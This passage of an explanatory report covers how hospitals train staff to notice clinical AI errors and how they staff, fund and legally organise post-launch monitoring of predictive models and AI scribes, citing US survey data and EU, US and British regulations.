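The number of unresolved warnings also doesn't measure how often clinicians noticed that the tool was wrong. Feedback of this kind could even increase automation bias, because clinicians have a reason to follow incorrect warnings too if managers praise a low number. A safer report would also count correct overrides, so that clinicians got credit for rejecting bad advice.

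Regular work without AI is meant to preserve the skill clinicians need to notice the tool's mistakes. The Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason to doubt that it does, because the endoscopists already worked without the software on some days. If the fall in their unaided detection rate was a real loss of skill, those days did not prevent it. Practice without AI may also have to include feedback on what the clinician missed, for example through reading old images with known answers.

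Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study tested scheduled practice as a remedy, and both measured how many growths endoscopists found, not whether they noticed faulty software. But unaided sessions also let the hospital measure how its staff perform without the tool, which it needs to know when deciding whether to pause the software.

### Whether to invest in teaching, design or monitoring

One could argue that hospitals should put their effort into design and monitoring rather than training. No course can teach a doctor to notice a modest fall in a model's sensitivity from the few relevant patients she sees. Giving 1,000 clinicians a 20-hour course also takes 20,000 hours, about 12 years of one person's full-time work. The hospital then has to train replacements as staff leave, whereas a software change reaches everyone on the same day.

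There is some trial evidence that display design can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports an experiment with 72 physicians, again with three flawed suggestions in six cases, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each suggestion, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour based on the average from three language models of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). According to its entry on ClinicalTrialsFinder, the trial required at least 10 hours of earlier training, so the display helped physicians who had already been trained.

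The traffic light may work less well on real errors. The researchers planted the errors in the trial, so other models had a good chance of spotting them. When a language model makes a mistake on its own, models trained on similar text may make the same mistake, and the light would be green. A physician who trusted it would be worse off than one without it. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which one helped.

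The main reply to the case against teaching is that design and monitoring need trained people too. A control chart doesn't help someone who mistakes late diagnoses for a drop in sensitivity. Clinicians also see some failures long before they show up on a chart. At Michigan, nurses reported the excess sepsis alerts. When an AI scribe invents a blood pressure reading, the doctor in the room may be the only person who can tell. Miller similarly says that a competent clinician also needs a capable organisation.

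Teaching staff to report misses could also make monitoring more sensitive. In the earlier example of a hospital with 100 doctors, staff reported one miss in 50, so managers saw only 4 reports one year and 7 the next. If a short course raised reporting to one in five, managers would see 40 and then 66, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. Because the course would increase the number of reports, the hospital would need a new baseline after everyone had taken it.

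If a hospital has limited time, I would therefore start by training analysts and committee members and giving clinicians an hour on each important tool, including how to report a problem with it. The trials give no good reason to expect that a long general course would better help staff detect silent failures. Clinicians need more than an hour on scribes and other tools that write text, because they have to catch individual errors that no dashboard will show.

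## Who does the monitoring: roles, hours, money and legal duties

Even well-trained staff can't detect a failing model unless their hospital gives them time to look. The best evidence on how many US hospitals do so comes from the American Hospital Association's yearly IT survey. The association sends it to every hospital's chief executive and asks that the person who knows most about health IT, usually the chief information officer, complete it.

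*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses two years of hospital survey answers for the federal health IT office. About half of hospitals responded in 2024, and the researchers weighted their answers to represent the rest. That year, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into the patient record. The table shows how many of them had checked their models on their own data.

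| Check | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | At least a few models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 74% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | Not asked | 58% | 79% |

In 2024, 18% of hospitals answered "don't know" to the question about monitoring. If Chang and colleagues included those answers in the total, as their notes suggest, they account for most of the other 21%, and only about 3% of hospitals said that they did no monitoring. A chief information officer who doesn't know whether anyone monitors the models is unlikely to receive the alarms.

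The 79% may also overstate how much monitoring hospitals do, because the association asked only about "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring". A hospital that reviewed its sepsis score once, six months after launch, could truthfully give the same answer as one that checks it twice a week.

### Why the published figures disagree

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey but found that 53% of hospitals with predictive models monitored all or most of them after launch. This is lower than the 58% figure, probably because the paper included hospitals whose models run outside the patient record. About a third of the hospitals did none of the three checks on most of their models.

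Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026) review 22 studies in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* and report that only 58.1% of hospitals monitored models after launch in 2024. That matches the federal figure for hospitals that monitor all or most of their models, so it appears to leave out the 20% that monitor some or a few. They also write that "the majority (47.4%)" of hospitals did not evaluate accuracy after launch, but 47.4% is not a majority, and the figure comes from a different study. They state that most monitoring hospitals lacked continuous drift detection, but this needs other evidence because the 2024 survey had no question about drift.

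The amount of AI that hospitals need to monitor is growing quickly. In the 2025 survey reported in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), 81% of hospitals used some form of AI and 77% used generative AI, which includes the language models behind scribes. Excluding tools outside the patient record, as the 2024 figure did, generative AI use roughly doubled in a year, from 32% to 61%. The paper covers only adoption, so it doesn't show whether monitoring kept up.

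In Everson and colleagues' data, hospitals that monitored most of their predictive models were about as likely as other hospitals to already use generative AI (40% compared with 39%), but they were much more likely to be planning to start within a year (39% compared with 18%).

The American Hospital Association (2026) now asks hospitals separately about monitoring predictive and generative tools for "accuracy, bias or impact". The answers should show how many hospitals check their AI scribes after launch, but they still won't show how often.

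The blog post *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) makes a much bleaker claim. It describes a review of 12 clinical AI studies, none of which reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. The post doesn't name the review, so the count is hard to verify. Even if the count is right, it doesn't support the post's claim that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent", because a paper about building and launching a model may not describe what came next. Michigan's clinical AI committee switched off its sepsis alerts after nurses complained, so such oversight exists. If the 12 studies were a random sample of deployments, up to about 22% of all deployments could still have a formal mechanism.

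### Which hospitals monitor least

Chang and colleagues also compared kinds of hospital in 2024. The last column appears to count hospitals that monitor all or most of their models.

| Hospitals | Use predictive AI | Monitor after launch, among users |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 beds | 59% | 53% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 80% | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 65% |
| Rural | 56% | 51% |
| Urban | 81% | 62% |
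| Independent | 37% | 38% |
| Part of a hospital group | 86% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 48% |
| Non-profit | 80% | 56% |
| For-profit | 69% | 81% |

Belonging to a hospital group seems to matter more than size. The gap in monitoring between grouped and independent hospitals is 24 percentage points, twice the gap between the largest and smallest hospitals. A group can hire one team for all its hospitals, while an independent hospital has to find its own staff. But these are simple comparisons, and independent hospitals may differ in other ways, such as which record system they use.

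The 81% figure among for-profit hospitals is surprising and may reflect a few companies more than ownership. If one head office answers for dozens of hospitals, a single policy can change the average substantially.

In 2023, 61% of hospitals with predictive models checked the models' accuracy locally and 44% checked for bias, according to the University of Minnesota's summary of a study by Nong and colleagues of 2,425 hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that these checks were more common at hospitals with higher profit margins, at members of health systems and at hospitals that built their own models. Healthcare Dive quotes the study on a "growing digital divide" between rich and poor hospitals.

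Small remote hospitals lag less in adopting language models than in adopting predictive AI, which could make their lag in monitoring more serious. In 2025, those that the US government designates as "critical access" were 8 percentage points less likely than comparable hospitals to use predictive AI, but Richwine and colleagues found no statistically significant difference for generative AI. Many of these hospitals may therefore be starting with AI scribes, whose performance is harder to measure than that of risk scores, and with little experience of monitoring any AI.

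### Shared accountability

When the association asked who was accountable for evaluating predictive models, 74% of hospitals named more than one person or group, and 38% named at least four. The most common answer was a committee for predictive AI (66%), followed by department leaders (60%). IT staff came last at 41%, even though many of the faults described earlier began in codes and data feeds that they look after.

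Chang and colleagues compare this arrangement to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check financial models. That works because each group has a different job. A hospital where four groups are accountable could divide the work in the same way, or each group could assume that another is doing it. The survey can't show which is the case. Market-research firm Black Book found that a third of hospitals said ownership was unclear between their IT, quality and compliance teams (reported by HIT Consultant, 2025). Only 29% had policies in force for listing and approving their models.

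Hospitals can avoid this confusion by giving each role a task that nobody else has. The accountable executive provides the money and decides who may pause a tool. For each model, a clinical owner judges whether its errors matter to patients, a data analyst produces and interprets the figures, and an IT engineer keeps the inputs working and reports changes. A safety officer traces patients who may have been harmed and handles reporting outside the hospital. In a small hospital, one person may hold several of these roles, but a clinical owner who championed a tool should not be its only judge.

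### How many hours it takes

Suppose a hospital has 40 models and spends 6 hours reviewing each one every quarter. The reviews take 960 hours a year. Eight investigations a year, at 40 hours each, bring the total to 1,280 hours, or 0.8 of a full-time post at 1,600 working hours a year. The next table shows one way to divide the work. All the hours are assumptions.

| Role | Per quarterly review | Per investigation | Total per year |
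|---|---|---|---|
| Data analyst | 3 hours | 16 hours | 608 hours |
| Clinical owners | 1.5 hours | 12 hours | 336 hours |
| IT engineer | 1 hour | 8 hours | 224 hours |
| Safety officer | 0.5 hours | 4 hours | 112 hours |
| Total | 6 hours | 40 hours | 1,280 hours |

Hiring one person for four days a week would therefore not be enough, because the hospital also needs more than 300 hours from clinicians who would otherwise be seeing patients, and someone to cover for the analyst during holidays. The total leaves out the executive's time and committee meetings.

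Hospitals that used AI for at least one purpose in 2025 used it for an average of 9.4 of the 16 purposes on the association's list. If each purpose meant one model, monitoring nine models would take about 290 hours a year at the same rates, or less than a fifth of a post. The true number of models is probably higher, because a hospital may use several tools for one purpose, especially in radiology. Forty models is more realistic for a large hospital or hospital group.

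The Mayo Clinic's team checks its palliative care model every Monday and Thursday, which suggests that quarterly reviews are too rare for an important model. If each check took 15 minutes, 104 checks a year would take 26 hours, about as long as four quarterly reviews. But a broken data feed could go unnoticed for three months under the quarterly schedule and for only four days under Mayo's. A quick look at inputs and scores can't replace a review of accuracy, so a hospital that added Mayo's checks for its 10 riskiest models would need 260 more hours a year, bringing the total to 1,540, or almost one full-time post.

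Labeling cases can take more staff time than the rest of the monitoring. A radiologist who spent two minutes on each X-ray would need 27 hours to re-read the about 800 "normal" ones needed to detect a doubling in the AI's missed findings. Reading the same number of charts for a sepsis score would take a clinician 133 hours at 10 minutes each, more than five times as long as a year of quarterly reviews for that model. A hospital doesn't have the staff time to do this for all 40 models, so it has to choose the few where a missed patient would come to the most harm.

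### What hospitals spend

In a late-2025 Black Book survey of 182 hospital leaders, the median hospital planned to spend 4.2% of its 2026 IT quality or safety budget on AI governance and safety (Advisory Board, 2025). The median was 6.8% at large health systems and 2.3% at small hospitals. This is weak evidence because the sample is small and the budgets may exclude clinicians' time, but the gap between large and small hospitals is consistent with the federal survey.

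Small hospitals spend a smaller share of a smaller budget. Suppose a full-time analyst costs $150,000 a year. A large system with a budget of $5 million would spend $340,000 at the median rate, enough for more than two analysts. A small hospital with a budget of $500,000 would spend $11,500, enough for about 120 hours of analyst time. That is less than half the time nine models would need in the illustration, and it leaves no money for software.

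According to HIT Consultant, Black Book advises hospitals to move another two or three percentage points of this budget to AI governance. For the small hospital, three points would add $15,000 and bring the total to about 280 hours. That would nearly cover the nine models, if the hospital could find someone with the right skills to work a few hours a week.

Short staffing also makes monitoring more necessary. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* warns that automation bias may be stronger when radiologists are tired or too few to supervise the AI properly. Hospitals that struggle to pay for an analyst may therefore also have clinicians who are more likely to miss the AI's mistakes.

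### Options for a small hospital

A hospital that can't build its own team can ask someone else to do part of the work. Each arrangement has a weakness.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Conflict of interest | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier monitors its own product | Knows the model and sees many customers | Bad results could cost it sales | Local changes in codes, equipment and treatment |
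| Hospitals share a regional service | One skilled team serves everyone | May hesitate to criticise members who fund it | What staff on the ward know |
| A professional society runs a registry | Compares the same product across hospitals | May favour its own profession's role | Faults that affect every hospital equally |

Monitoring by the supplier is the easiest to arrange. In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the company that supplied their patient-record system, which already handles the data. But the supplier decides what to measure. For example, Epic's choice of labels helped make version 1 of its sepsis model look better than it did in outside tests. A hospital that relies on its supplier should at least agree with it on the labels and see the results for its own patients.

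A regional service would give independent hospitals something like what members of a hospital group already have. Pooling their data can also reveal some faults sooner. A small hospital can need more than two months to collect enough sepsis cases to reveal a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 75%. Ten such hospitals together would collect enough in a week, so the service could detect a bad update that affected them all. But if a new laboratory code lowered sensitivity at just one hospital, the pooled figure would fall only from 85% to 84%. The service would have to examine that hospital separately, which would again take two months of cases. Counts of missing inputs would show this fault much sooner, so the service should track them for each hospital.

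Richwine and colleagues mention two possible sources of help in the US. The Health AI Partnership has a network of healthcare sites, and the federal Rural Health Transformation Program may help rural hospitals build their capacity. Each hospital still needs someone of its own who can answer a call from the shared service and switch off the tool.

Registries suit image-reading software best, because many hospitals use the same products and radiologists' reports provide quick labels. The American College of Radiology runs one, Assess-AI. A hospital can learn from a registry that its AI disagrees with radiologists twice as often as the same AI does elsewhere, which would point to a local fault. But if the product got worse everywhere in the same month, every hospital would still look average, so the registry would also have to compare each month with earlier ones.

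For most small hospitals, the best plan is probably for the supplier to report every version change, a shared service to analyse the figures, and someone at the hospital to count alerts and missing inputs each week. The count takes only an hour or so, and it lets the hospital notice a broken feed without waiting for anyone else.

### Who has a legal duty to watch

Much of the law on medical AI places continuing duties on manufacturers, who have data on a hospital's patients only if the hospital shares it. Conteh and colleagues describe US oversight as split among several agencies, none of which is responsible for a tool from approval to daily use. The table separates binding rules from guidance and shows where governments have proposed or adopted changes.

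| Rule | Who has to act | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device law | Manufacturers; hospitals for some incidents | Complaints, corrections and incident reports | In force |
| US health IT rule, HTI-1 | Developers of certified record systems | Information about the predictive tools they supply | Applied from January 2025; removal proposed in December 2025 |
| US anti-discrimination rule, section 1557 | Hospitals that receive federal funds | Discrimination caused by decision-support tools | Applied from May 2025 |
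| Joint Commission guidance | Hospitals | Governance, local monitoring, training | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Developers and hospitals | Staff knowledge of AI | Applied from February 2025; softening proposed in November 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Hospitals using high-risk AI | Monitoring, human oversight, logs | Adopted but postponed |
| British device surveillance rules | Manufacturers | Surveillance plans and incident reports | In force since June 2025 |
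| NHS standard DCB0160 | NHS organisations in England | Clinical risks of health IT | Mandatory standard |

In the United States, device law does not cover every clinical model, because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device. Among other conditions, excluded software must not analyse medical images and must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations. Image-reading AI therefore remains a device, but a simple risk calculator may fall outside device law. The Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on these exclusions in January 2026, but such guidance is not binding.

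HTI-1 requires developers to disclose how they tested a predictive tool and how they keep checking that it works. The rule places no duties on hospitals, but they could use these disclosures to find out whether a supplier has checked its model since launch. Because the government has proposed removing these requirements, hospitals should check the current rule before relying on it and ask for the same information in their contracts.

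The anti-discrimination rule comes closer to requiring hospitals to check a tool's results. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. The rule doesn't require them to detect a model that has started to perform equally badly for all patients.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It recommends that hospitals monitor AI tools after launch, report safety problems confidentially and train their staff. This guidance is the closest match to the work described here, but it is voluntary. Conteh and colleagues propose making oversight committees and monitoring protocols mandatory, which would need new law or regulation.

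**European Union.** Article 26 of the AI Act sets duties for organisations that use high-risk AI. Much medical AI will count as high-risk because it is part of a device that needs independent certification. Hospitals will have to monitor these systems according to the supplier's instructions, assign trained people with the authority to oversee them, and keep the system logs for at least six months. If they suspect a serious risk, they will have to stop using the system and tell the supplier.

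These duties do not yet bind hospitals. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Until then, manufacturers still have to monitor their products under the EU's device law.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required developers and users of AI to make sure, as far as they could, that their staff understood it well enough. The European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on governments to encourage staff training. A hospital should therefore check the adopted text before deciding whether training is compulsory.

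Since June 2025, manufacturers selling medical devices in Great Britain have had to follow more detailed rules on collecting safety data and reporting serious incidents. Separately, DCB0160, a standard for introducing health IT, requires hospitals in England to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, and to manage each system's risks while it is in use. The standard covers health software in general and doesn't set a minimum sensitivity or a schedule for measuring it.

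A hospital with no specific duty to monitor may still be liable if a patient is harmed. The radiology societies' statement says that when care falls below an acceptable standard, responsibility may extend to the developer and the hospital as well as the clinician. A hospital that had promised its regulator or insurer to monitor a model, then left the monitoring post vacant, would find it hard to blame the supplier.

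Contracts can fill some of the gaps in the law. A useful contract would require the supplier to announce every new version before installing it, give the hospital access to its own inputs and scores, and let an outside team audit the results. It would also specify who pays for an investigation. A small hospital has little power to negotiate such terms alone, which is another reason to buy jointly with neighbouring hospitals.
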